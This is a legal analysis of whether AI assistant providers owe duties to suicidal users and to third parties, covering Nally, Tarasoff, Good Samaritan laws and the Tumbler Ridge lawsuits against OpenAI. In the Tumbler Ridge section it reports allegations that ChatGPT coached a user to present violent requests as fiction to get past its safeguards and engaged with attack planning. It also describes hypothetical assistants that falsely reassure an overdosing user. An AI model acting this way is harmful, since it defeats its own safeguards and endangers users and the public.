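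Section 38 of the Restatement lets a court base a duty on a statute that requires one person to protect another, even if the statute does not mention lawsuits. In the Restatement's illustration, a landlord ignores a local ordinance requiring working locks and a burglar gets in. Schwartz and Appel argue that this gives judges almost unlimited room to invent duties. Section 38 could matter for assistants as states pass laws on how chatbots must respond to suicidal users, since a plaintiff could cite such a law as the basis for a duty the common law never recognised.

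### Special relationships

§ 40 lists relationships that carry a duty of reasonable care:

- carriers and their passengers
- innkeepers and their guests
- businesses and people on premises that are open to the public
- employers and employees who are in imminent danger, or injured and helpless
- schools and their students
- landlords and their tenants
- custodians and the people in their custody

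Courts may recognize other relationships that create a duty to protect. The California Supreme Court added colleges and their students in *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), after a student stabbed a classmate in a UCLA chemistry laboratory. The court looked for a relationship in which one party depends on the other and the other has control. It also noted that such duties protect a limited community, not the public at large, and that the party owing the duty often benefits from the relationship.

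A general-purpose assistant meets some of these criteria, since the provider profits and some users come to depend on the assistant. But several hundred million users are nearly the general public, and the provider controls nothing in their lives except its own product. A provider can also cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a man died from fentanyl-laced heroin after using a website to find a dealer. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, refused to treat the site like a shop with customers on its premises. It also held that the site's recommendations and alerts were neutral functions that had not created the risk. That second holding is less useful to OpenAI, because ChatGPT writes the text its users read.

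A court might still find a special relationship with a particular user, such as a teenager who has confided in the assistant every night for months, but it seems unlikely to find one with someone who opened the assistant to fix a spreadsheet.

### Undertakings

Someone who starts to help takes on a duty to do it properly. Section 323 of the Second Restatement, quoted in HuffPost's *Introduction to the Law of Negligent Performance of an Undertaking*, applies to services that the defendant should recognise as necessary for another's protection. Section 42 of the Third Restatement is broader, covering any service that the defendant knows or should know will reduce a risk of physical harm, whether paid or free, and whether for one person or a class of people.

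The plaintiff must also show either that the careless performance made the risk greater than it would have been with no service, or that somebody relied on the defendant to take care. For example, when a school volunteers to supply crossing guards and then fails to send them, parents who would have walked their children to school have stayed at home because they relied on the guards.

Under § 44, a rescuer who *takes charge* of a person who appears helpless must use reasonable care while in charge and must not leave the person worse off by stopping. Courts mostly apply this rule to physical rescues. If a court extended it to a long conversation with a suicidal user, an assistant that abruptly closed the chat could put its provider in breach, which is another reason to doubt that assistants should end such conversations automatically.

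### The spreadsheet conversation under these rules

Version B is ordinary negligence and needs no exception. The assistant told the man that the amount he took was harmless, which gave him a reason to stay away from hospital and so increased his danger. A judge who instead treated the reassurance as an undertaking would reach the same result, because the man relied on it.

In version A, the assistant ignored his mention of an overdose. He swallowed the tablets before he wrote, the assistant had nothing to do with it, and correcting a formula is not a service that protects anyone from poisoning. A public promise by the provider to look after users in danger would help his case only if he had relied on it, because breaking the promise did not increase his risk. OpenAI, for example, says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT will encourage users to contact crisis lines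 or emergency services when appropriate. But a man who mentions an overdose in passing was probably not relying on the software to save him.

Version C is an undertaking, though a small one. A provider whose assistant gives out an emergency number has to give a correct one. If the line was dead, or belonged to another country, and he lost time as a result, he would have a decent claim. If the number was right, his best argument is that the assistant may have suggested the matter was not urgent by returning to the formula as if nothing had happened. If he can show that this kept him at his desk, version C becomes more like version B. § 44 does not help him, because he could still use a telephone.

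These results are uncomfortable. The provider is safest in version A, where the assistant did nothing for him at all.

### Is an assistant that replies always acting?

Plaintiffs can argue that this problem doesn't arise because an assistant, unlike a bystander who does nothing, acts every time it answers a message. In version A, the assistant processed the man's message and sent a reply that left out the only thing that mattered.

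The Third Restatement gives this some support. Abraham and Kendrick quote a comment on § 37, under which the proper question is whether the actor's "entire conduct created a risk of harm". Failing to brake is an omission, but that does not excuse a driver who hits a pedestrian, because the driving as a whole created the risk. Plaintiffs can argue that offering an assistant to the public is like driving, and that ignoring a user's overdose is like failing to brake.

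Abraham and Kendrick go further and argue that the line between misfeasance and nonfeasance cannot be drawn at all. Their best evidence comes from cases about landlords who fit poor locks. Courts once held that such a landlord had done nothing and owed no duty when an intruder attacked a tenant. Since the 1970s courts have generally found a duty, but some describe it as an exceptional duty to protect and others as the ordinary duty to be careful, though the landlord's behaviour is the same. Abraham and Kendrick find similar confusion in cases about hotels and shops. They would drop the labels and limit liability in other ways, such as asking whether a precaution was reasonable or the harm was foreseeable.

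The provider's best answer is that the comment on § 37 is about creating a risk, which is different from merely acting. Suppose the man had been on the telephone to his accountant and mentioned the overdose, and the accountant replied that the total was wrong because of row 14. The accountant has acted, by speaking, and has behaved appallingly, but he has not made the tablets any more dangerous, so the no-rescue rule still protects him. If speaking were enough to lose that protection, the rule would not cover anyone in conversation with the person in danger, and conversation is how people often learn of a danger. The landlord's case is different because a broken lock makes an attack more likely.

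This answer is probably right for version A, but it assumes that the assistant's reply made no difference to what the man did, which could be false. Someone who types a frightening fact into a chat window may be half asking for a reaction, and a brisk correction of the formula may affect what they do next. Some heavy users may also tell an assistant things they would otherwise have told a husband or a sister, who would have called an ambulance. A plaintiff with evidence of that would have shown that the provider increased the risk. The always-acting argument is therefore much stronger in a case about months of intimate conversation than in one about a single remark.

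### What the California Supreme Court decided in *Nally*

The closest precedent in California, where most of the ChatGPT suits are, is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (Lucas, 1988). The case arose from the suicide of Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of the church who had discussed his troubles with several of its pastors. About three weeks before he died, he took an overdose of an antidepressant. In hospital he told two pastors, separately, that he was sorry he had not succeeded. Both assumed that the staff already knew about his state of mind, and neither told anyone. One of the pastors then took Nally into his home and encouraged him to keep his appointments with a psychiatrist.

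Nally's parents sued. The Court of Appeal held that counsellors who are not therapists must refer suicidal people to professionals who can treat them. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision and found that the church had owed Nally no such duty.

Chief Justice Lucas, writing for the majority, reasoned that earlier cases had required defendants to prevent a suicide only when the patient was in a hospital's care. Psychiatrists could also be liable for malpractice against their own patients. The pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings, and foreseeing that he might kill himself was not enough to create a duty.

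Lucas also called the link between the pastors' conduct and the death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, and his parents had rejected advice to put him in a psychiatric hospital. The majority feared that a duty to refer would stifle free and religious counselling, and that people would stop confiding in anyone if they thought it could lead to involuntary commitment. It also doubted that a court could set one standard of care for so many denominations.

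The majority left a gap in a footnote. Its opinion did not rule out liability for untrained counsellors "who hold themselves out as professionals".

Justice Kaufman, joined by Justice Broussard, agreed that the church should win but thought its pastors had owed Nally a minimal duty to recognise the limits of their own competence and advise him to seek medical care. Kaufman relied on evidence that the church claimed much more than ordinary pastoral skill. One pastor had written a guide that listed deep depression, suicide and schizophrenia among the problems a biblical counsellor could handle. Kaufman thought the pastors had met this duty because they had repeatedly urged Nally to see doctors. The duty he described is close to what a minimum standard of behaviour for AI assistants might require, but only two of the seven justices supported it.

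### How far an assistant resembles a pastor

OpenAI can cite *Nally* against any claim that ChatGPT should have sent a user to a professional, and the trial judge in San Francisco has to follow it where it applies. Plaintiffs will argue that *Nally* doesn't apply because an assistant is too unlike a pastor.

The comparison with Nally favours the provider on the question of control. A pastor visited Nally in hospital and gave him a place to stay, and the court still found too little control to support a duty. An assistant cannot see the user, take away the tablets or knock on the door. It can only change what it says, although a duty to refer would require no more than that.

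The question of payment favours a plaintiff suing over an AI assistant. The church's senior pastor testified about counselling that "We aren't paid for that", and Lucas emphasised that the law should not discourage "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships". An assistant, by contrast, is a commercial product, and even the free version exists to build a business, so a court need not worry that liability will deter volunteers.

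The church had about 30 counsellors for more than 10,000 people, and a duty to refer would have required each counsellor to learn to judge suicide risk. A provider, by contrast, can change the replies every user receives by changing its assistant once. Its mistakes also reach every user, so a rule that made the assistant too quick to raise the alarm would disturb many people who were in no danger.

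Stored conversations make it easier to prove what a user told an assistant. The justices in *Nally* disagreed about what one pastor had understood when Nally said that he could not "cope", and the pastor's own notes contradicted his testimony. A chatbot's provider may have the whole conversation, and in the Raine case the provider allegedly also had a risk score for each message. But a stored conversation doesn't show that any person knew about the danger. The pastors heard Nally say that he wished he had died, whereas possibly nobody at a provider ever reads the user's words.

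Plaintiffs may also rely on the gap in the footnote. OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress and consults a network of more than 260 physicians. A lawyer could present this as a claim to professional skill. The argument is weak, because consulting doctors is different from posing as one, and a company should be able to say that it took advice. An assistant's statement that it could treat a user's depression would be much closer to the pastor's guide.

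*Nally* is a serious obstacle to claims like version A, but a weaker one where a plaintiff alleges that the assistant encouraged suicide or gave false reassurance. The trial judge in *Nally* found no evidence that the pastors had said anything that contributed to the death.

### The *Rowland* factors

The majority in *Nally* weighed a list of policy considerations from *Rowland v. Christian* (Peters, 1968). James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when the handle of a bathroom tap broke in his hand, severing tendons and nerves. She had known that it was cracked and had not warned him. Traditional law gave social guests little protection against defects in a host's home. The California Supreme Court abandoned that approach and began from the state's Civil Code, under which everyone is responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Judges should make exceptions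 only where public policy clearly supports them, after considering:

- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with the injury
- how much moral blame attaches to the conduct
- whether a duty would help to prevent future harm
- how heavily a duty would burden the defendant and affect the community
- whether insurance is available, and at what cost

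Foreseeability and the certainty of injury favour the man with the spreadsheet in every version, because providers expect users to mention overdoses and he was badly hurt. The connection between the assistant's conduct and his injury is closer when it falsely reassures him, which leads directly to his staying at home, than when it stays silent and leaves him where he was. Moral blame depends on what the company knew, so a provider that had seen its assistant skip over such remarks in testing would look more blameworthy than one that had not.

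Preventing future harm is a stronger reason for a duty here than it was in *Nally*, because one change to an assistant can protect every later user. The burden depends on what the duty would require. Giving an emergency number costs almost nothing, but paying people to read every alarming message would be expensive and intrusive. Insurance is hard to assess because no court has yet held a chatbot company liable for an injury, so insurers have no verdicts to go by.

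In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (Kruger, 2021), three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's national body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. Justice Kruger's opinion requires a court to find a special relationship, or some other circumstance that creates a duty to protect, before asking whether the *Rowland* factors justify limiting that duty. The factors therefore cannot create a duty themselves. According to Justia's *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, the claim was allowed to proceed only against the national body.

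The factors can therefore reduce an existing duty to protect someone but cannot create one, so the dispute over who created the danger is decisive. If the provider's conduct increased the risk, as in version B, the Civil Code's general duty applies, and the provider has to persuade the judge that policy justifies an exception. If it did not, as in version A, the plaintiff normally loses before the judge reaches the factors, even if the provider could easily have given him a number to call.

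### Two kinds of Good Samaritan law

People use the name "Good Samaritan law" for statutes that protect those who help and for statutes that punish those who do not.

*Immunity for helpers.* Every American state limits the liability of people who give emergency help. California's main provision, section 1799.102 of the Health and Safety Code, covers anyone who acts in good faith and "not for compensation" at the scene of an emergency. In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that an earlier version did not protect a woman who had pulled her friend from a crashed car, because that was not medical care. The legislature responded by extending the immunity to non-medical help. Ordinary helpers remain liable for gross negligence and for wilful or wanton misconduct.

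Software cannot claim this immunity because it is not a person. A company might, since the legal code defines "person" to include corporations. It would then have to show that its help was unpaid and that a reply sent from a data centre counts as help "at the scene", which stretches the phrase's ordinary meaning. On payment, the provider could argue that subscribers pay for the assistant in general and not for emergency care, but the legislature wrote the provision to encourage volunteers. This poor fit is one reason for proposals to create a new immunity for AI providers.

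Immunity also imposes no duty. In version A it would be irrelevant, because the provider gave no help that needed protecting.

Vermont requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, unless doing so would be dangerous or interfere with important duties to others, or someone else is already helping. A wilful violation is punishable by a fine of up to $100. Minnesota has a similar duty for people at the scene of an emergency, who can meet it by trying to get help from the police or medical staff. Violating it is a petty misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $300.

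Germany and France treat the matter more seriously. Under § 323c of the German criminal code, a person who fails to give necessary help in an accident or emergency, when they could reasonably be expected to, faces up to a year in prison. The victim may also be able to sue, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that § 323c exists partly to protect the individual in danger. A suicide attempt can count as an accident for this purpose, though the same court held in 2019 that nobody has to rescue a person against a freely formed wish to die. Article 223-6 of the French penal code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril, either personally or by calling for help, when they could have done so without risk. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine.

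The help these laws require includes calling an ambulance, and an assistant could easily have urged the man to do that. But the laws punish people who know of the danger and choose not to act. No employee reads the spreadsheet conversation, so nobody at the provider knows that he is in danger, and a court would probably not treat the software's processing of his message as knowledge held by the company. In any case, German criminal law applies only to human beings, and French courts can convict a company only for what its governing bodies or representatives did on its behalf. Providers' exposure under these laws would increase if employees read conversations about danger, as some now do.

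### Does undertaking liability punish safeguards?

Trusted Contact, the optional alert feature that OpenAI introduced in May 2026, lets a user nominate a person, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring raises a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and encourages the user to get in touch with that person directly. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation. OpenAI says it tries to complete these reviews in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that suggests checking in and includes none of the conversation.

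A provider's lawyer might advise against building such a feature. A company that offers no alerts has not undertaken to help, and under the no-rescue rule it may owe a suicidal user nothing. Once it offers them, § 42 applies, and a family can sue over an alert that came late or never came. If offering help exposes a company to liability it would otherwise avoid, a cautious company will not offer it. Schwartz and Appel object that § 42 extends such liability too far.

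But an undertaking creates a much smaller duty than this suggests. Suppose the man with the spreadsheet had nominated his sister through Trusted Contact, OpenAI's system had flagged his message, and the reviewers had taken five hours. The delay alone would give him no claim, because without the feature his sister would have received no alert at all. He would have to show that the feature left him worse off or that somebody relied on it. If his sister used to phone every evening but stopped because she trusted ChatGPT to alert her, the feature removed a protection he used to have, and it seems fair to expect reasonable care from the company that replaced it.

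OpenAI has also limited what it promises. Its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT "may" notify the contact, that the feature is not an emergency service, and that users should not rely on it alone for safety. The page also describes the feature as covering talk of suicide, so a remark that could refer to an accidental overdose might not trigger it. A court would consider these statements in deciding what OpenAI undertook and whether anyone's reliance was reasonable. They would not excuse reviewers who ignored an alarming conversation, but § 42 requires only reasonable care, and an honest misjudgement is not a breach.

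Leaving out a safeguard also has legal risks. Under strict product liability, a missing safeguard can be the design defect, and the Raines make that kind of argument about ChatGPT. A company that builds no safeguard avoids a narrow duty under § 42 but gives up a defence to that claim. OpenAI launched Trusted Contact while it was defending the coordinated California cases.

The worry is strongest when ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. A frightened user could assume that help was on its way and wait for it instead of calling an ambulance. If the reviewers then decided against an alert, or took too long, he would have relied on the feature in an emergency, and a sentence on a help page would be a weak answer to that. OpenAI could reduce both the danger and the liability by telling him in the same message that help may not come and that he should call emergency services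 now.

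## Deciding whether the provider must warn other people

When a user is in danger, Trusted Contact notifies someone the user has chosen. If the danger is to someone else, that person may not have an account or know that the conversation exists. The no-rescue rule also applies here, and the main American exception arose from a 1969 killing in Berkeley.

### *Tarasoff v. Regents*

Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, was seeing a psychologist, Lawrence Moore, at the campus hospital. In August 1969 he told Moore that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar for psychiatric assessment. The officers questioned him, thought he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's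 superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against the therapists. Justice Tobriner reasoned in five steps:

1. People generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers.
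2. An exception arises when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the potential victim.
3. A therapist's relationship with a patient is enough, even if the therapist has never met the victim.
4. The duty begins when the therapist concludes that the patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have concluded it by the standards of the profession.
5. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning her, calling the police or doing something else.

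People often call this a duty to warn. The court used that phrase in its 1974 ruling in the same case, but replaced it in 1976 with the broader duty to protect. Moore's call to the police did not clear him, because reasonable care might also have required someone to tell Tarasoff. The officers owed her no such duty, since they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

The therapists objected that warnings would betray patients' confidences. Tobriner answered that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted violence. He thought psychiatric predictions too unreliable to hold them liable for a danger they had failed to predict. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that patients would stop confiding and that nervous therapists would commit more of them. The parents later settled, so no jury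 decided whether the therapists had been careless.

### The limit in § 43.92

Four years later the same court considered a threat with no particular target. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, local parents or the offender's mother, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

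California's legislature went further in 1985. Under § 43.92 of the Civil Code, a psychotherapist is not liable for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". This removed most of the liability for dangers that a therapist should have spotted but did not, the part of *Tarasoff* that Mosk had disliked. A therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeal court held that a therapist could be liable even when the patient's father, rather than the patient, passed on the threat.

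Section 43.92 protects only psychotherapists, as the state's Evidence Code defines them, and OpenAI is not one. If a court extended the *Tarasoff* duty to providers, the statutory limit would not cover them, and they would owe strangers more than a psychiatrist does. A judge would probably avoid that result, either by applying the same limit to providers or by refusing to extend the duty.

### Why the court singled out therapists

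A therapist is trained to judge whether a patient is dangerous, and patients come to treatment partly to talk about the thoughts that would reveal it. The therapist also has some power over what happens next, such as changing the treatment or starting the process of committing the patient to hospital. Few other people who hear a threat have all of this, and a barman is not expected to assess threats even though he may hear more of them in a year than a psychologist does.

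A provider falls somewhere between the two. A user may tell its assistant more than they would tell any therapist, and the company can search the record and close the account. But it cannot examine the user or commit them to a hospital, and it may not know their real name. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients at a time, while a provider has hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom no employee will ever think about.

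The comparison is closer when a provider employs people to read alarming conversations and decide which to report. Such a provider has chosen to assess threats, and through its reviewers it may know about a particular user's violent plans in a way that a company relying only on software does not.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had such a team in June 2025, when its automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She had revealed violent thoughts to ChatGPT that spring, according to a lawsuit described in *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026). One of the suits says the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI considered referring the case to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided against it and banned the account. She opened a second one, which the company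 says it discovered only after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. CKOM reports that OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. Ten days after the shooting, the company publicly acknowledged that it had considered alerting the police the year before, according to AP (2026). Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted them.

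#### The decision not to call

OpenAI says the June 2025 conversations did not meet its threshold. In a letter to Canadian officials on 26 February, it said its reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

The plaintiffs, however, allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. In complaints filed in September, plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation, and that Altman ratified the decision. They make the allegation about Altman "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but do not yet have direct proof.

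Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no role. As Bond quotes him, Kwon disputes who decided and why, but does not deny that someone recommended a call. Discovery should settle whether someone did. That question matters more than Lehane's involvement, because a recommendation would show that trained staff had recognised the danger. A company can still owe a duty even if it had respectable reasons for rejecting such advice.

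#### What ChatGPT wrote

An amended complaint made public on 8 December 2026 quotes the chat logs at length. Mark Stacey, whose wife Shannda Aviugana-Durand was the educational assistant killed at the school, brought the suit. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent requests as fiction to get round its safeguards, wrote violent stories for her, and discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning. ChatGPT's last message allegedly came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

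*Mother Jones*, an American magazine, had already made some of this public in two articles about the conversations, published in the autumn. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises the articles, which reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device the shooter made on a 3D printer "super cute" and later suggested improvements.

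In a motion that EconoTimes dates to 6 December, OpenAI responds that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help in over 500 messages. It adds that more than 10,000 messages did not refer to the school or any plaintiff.

These figures are consistent with the complaint. An assistant can refuse 1,800 requests and still grant the one that matters, and a user who has learned to present her plans as fiction will be refused less often. The counts help OpenAI by suggesting that the safeguards often worked, but they also hurt it by showing that the software detected a problem with her requests 1,800 times. The statement about the school is more useful to the company because it bears on whether she had threatened anyone identifiable.

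#### The suits and the court

CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge* reports that seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026, calling the attack an "entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices". They accuse OpenAI of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar suits on 2 September, and British Columbia sued on 21 September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy."

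All these cases are in federal court in San Francisco, and OpenAI wants them moved to British Columbia. It argues that the shooting involves the province's police, mental health care, gun laws and schools, and that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Much of the evidence on causation would also have to come from witnesses whom a California court cannot compel to testify (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). These practical arguments are reasonable, but the argument about the province's interest became much weaker when the province itself chose to sue in California, on the ground that OpenAI made its decision there.

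Moving the cases to British Columbia would probably make them cheaper for OpenAI. In 1978, Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in that year's dollars, and British Columbia's law on fatal accidents does not compensate relatives for grief.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not yet decided where the cases should be heard or whether OpenAI is liable. OpenAI had asked her to seal the chat logs. In her main ruling so far, on 3 December 2026, she ordered their release with narrow redactions, chiefly of guidance on weapons and explosives. She said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as "a minor struggling with mental health issues". The hearing on the motion to dismiss is due on 11 February 2027.

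### How *Tarasoff* applies to Tumbler Ridge

The suits make two complaints that raise different legal problems. If ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar prepare, OpenAI added to the danger, and the ordinary duty of care applies even without a special relationship. If OpenAI only failed to call the police, the plaintiffs need an exception to the no-rescue rule, and *Tarasoff* is the obvious one to argue.

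The plaintiffs have a better case than most on what the provider knew, because people at OpenAI read the conversations and discussed calling the police. If the reviewers found a credible threat, even Mosk's narrow version of the duty would cover them, because they would have predicted the violence themselves. The spreadsheet conversation is different because no employee reads it.

The plaintiffs' largest difficulty is that the threat did not identify a target. A threat to shoot people at an unnamed school resembles the threat in *Thompson*, where the California Supreme Court ruled against the victim's family. The plaintiffs can sensibly reply that a small-town police force could have acted on the user's name alone, but *Thompson* rejected a duty to tell the police as well as a duty to tell parents. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the logs show that she wrote about her own school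 or her family in June 2025. OpenAI has said that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school, but that does not rule out a mention in others.

Canadian law might be slightly more favorable to the plaintiffs here. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that even lawyer-client confidentiality can be set aside when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. A school's students could well be such a group. But the decision permits disclosure and does not make anyone liable for damages for staying silent.

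No appellate court seems to have held that a software company has the same relationship with its users as a therapist has with patients. In *Nally*, California's highest court was reluctant to extend therapists' duties even to pastors who had counselled a suicidal man. A court that did recognize such a relationship between a software company and its users would probably limit the duty to warn to cases where the company's own staff had identified a danger. That limit is fair to the company, but it has the awkward effect of exempting providers that employ no reviewers, because their staff would never identify a danger.

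### An unknown plan and a known victim

Knowledge is harder to prove in *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360. If no reviewer saw his conversations before the attack, the plaintiff has to argue that the company should have known, which is the part of *Tarasoff* that California later cut back for therapists. That argument is also difficult to make in Florida, where an appeal court refused in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) to impose a *Tarasoff* duty even on psychiatrists, because it thought violence too hard to predict. The widow's stronger claim is therefore that ChatGPT helped with the planning. Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting.

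Unlike both shooting cases, *Doe v. OpenAI* involved an identified woman who asked for protection from a particular user. She sued under a pseudonym, and a judge kept his account blocked. OpenAI did not have to guess who was in danger, since she had come forward herself. *Ewing* is a useful precedent for someone in her position because it treats a credible report from a third person as sufficient notice.

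She also asked for something a provider can easily do. Blocking an account doesn't require deciding whether to send armed officers to someone's door, and if the block is a mistake, the user loses a subscription. A judge can keep an account blocked without deciding that the company owed anybody a duty of care, so the order is weak evidence on liability. It does suggest that courts will act quickly when a named person is at risk and an easy precaution is available. That precaution is limited because a blocked user may have another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

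### How many alarms would be false

Plaintiffs in these cases sue after an attack has happened, but a provider has to identify the attacker beforehand. The following calculation uses only invented figures to show why this is difficult.

Suppose an assistant has a billion users, and 1,000 of them plan an attack in a given year. A detector catches 90 per cent of the planners, which gives 900 correct flags. It also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 100,000 people who are planning nothing. Of roughly 100,900 flags, only about one in 112 is correct. Even a detector this accurate produces mostly false flags, because innocent users outnumber planners by about a million to one.

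Suppose that people review every flag before anyone calls the police. The result depends on how strict the reviewers are. In the table, lenient reviewers report 90 per cent of the real planners and 1 per cent of the others to the police. Strict reviewers, who require evidence of a credible and imminent plan, report half of the real planners and 0.1 per cent of the others.

| Who the provider reports | Planners reported | Innocent users reported | Share of reports that are real | Planners missed |
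|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | 900 | about 100,000 | under 1% | 100 |
| Those who pass lenient review | 810 | about 1,000 | about 45% | 190 |
| Those who pass strict review | 450 | about 100 | about 82% | 550 |

Having staff review the flags turns an unusable list into a useful one. At half an hour per flag, this would take about 50,000 hours a year, or about 28 full-time staff. A large provider cannot plausibly call that an unbearable burden.

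The accuracy figures are much more doubtful, because reviewers see only text, and a teenager's revenge fantasy, a novelist's draft and a real plan can read alike. If reviewers reported 10 per cent of the innocent users instead of 1 per cent, only about one report in 13 would concern a real plan.

A wrong report can do serious harm. Officers who expect a gunman arrive ready to shoot, and in 2017 police in Wichita, Kansas, killed an unarmed man, Andrew Finch, after a hoax emergency call sent them to his door. Less drastic errors can still lead to a search, a night in a psychiatric ward or a police record. Human review does not prevent every error. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that a reviewer had looked at photographs a father took of his small son for a doctor, and that Google had then referred the father to the police. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

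Even a correct report can have bad consequences. After the campus police questioned Poddar, he stopped seeing his therapist, who was the person best placed to notice that he was getting worse.

The arithmetic rules out a duty to report every flag, but not a duty to report a user whom trained reviewers think dangerous. If 1,000 unnecessary visits a year also led the police to 810 people planning attacks, most people would accept those visits. The strict threshold looks worse on these figures than it first appears, because it spares 900 innocent people a visit but misses another 360 planners.

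The police may also know things that reviewers cannot. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* reports that the RCMP had seized guns from Van Rootselaar's home and returned them after their owner went to court. An OpenAI reviewer reading about gun violence could not have known that. An officer who had both pieces of information might have judged the danger differently, though the police had already intervened once and the shooting still happened.

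### The privacy objection

People tell assistants things they would tell nobody else, because the conversation feels private. Many would stop if they knew that a frightening sentence could bring the police, including people who may badly need to talk about unwanted violent thoughts they will never act on, and users in countries where the police are the danger. Clark made much the same objection to *Tarasoff*.

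Some evidence supports Clark's worry. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates across American states as they adopted different versions of the therapist's duty, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided the most dangerous patients. A comparison between states cannot show which, and other changes in those states could account for part of the difference. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

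The reply is that OpenAI had already scanned Van Rootselaar's conversations, had its staff read them, and closed her account. Calling the police would have intruded further, but her expectation of privacy had largely gone by then. Privacy laws generally don't forbid such a call either. The US Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about users' messages, lets them alert American authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Canada's private-sector privacy law has a similar exception. In the sealing dispute, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the US Act applies to ChatGPT.

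These exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it. Privacy is therefore a good argument for a narrow duty, under which only trained staff can refer a case to the police and they share no more of the conversation than necessary. It is a weaker argument for no duty once a company's own reviewers have concluded that somebody may die.

### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*, OpenAI's rule in June 2025 was to refer a user to the police only if it found a "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm. OpenAI published a version of this rule that August, saying that reviewers who found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others "may refer it to law enforcement". The company said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

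This rule was stricter than California's rule for therapists in requiring that the danger be imminent. Section 43.92 requires a serious threat but does not mention imminence, so it would cover a patient who says he will kill his wife next spring. OpenAI's reviewers could have recognised a real danger in June 2025 and still found that it was not imminent, and the attack came eight months later. OpenAI's rule was looser in another respect, because its published wording did not require an identifiable victim.

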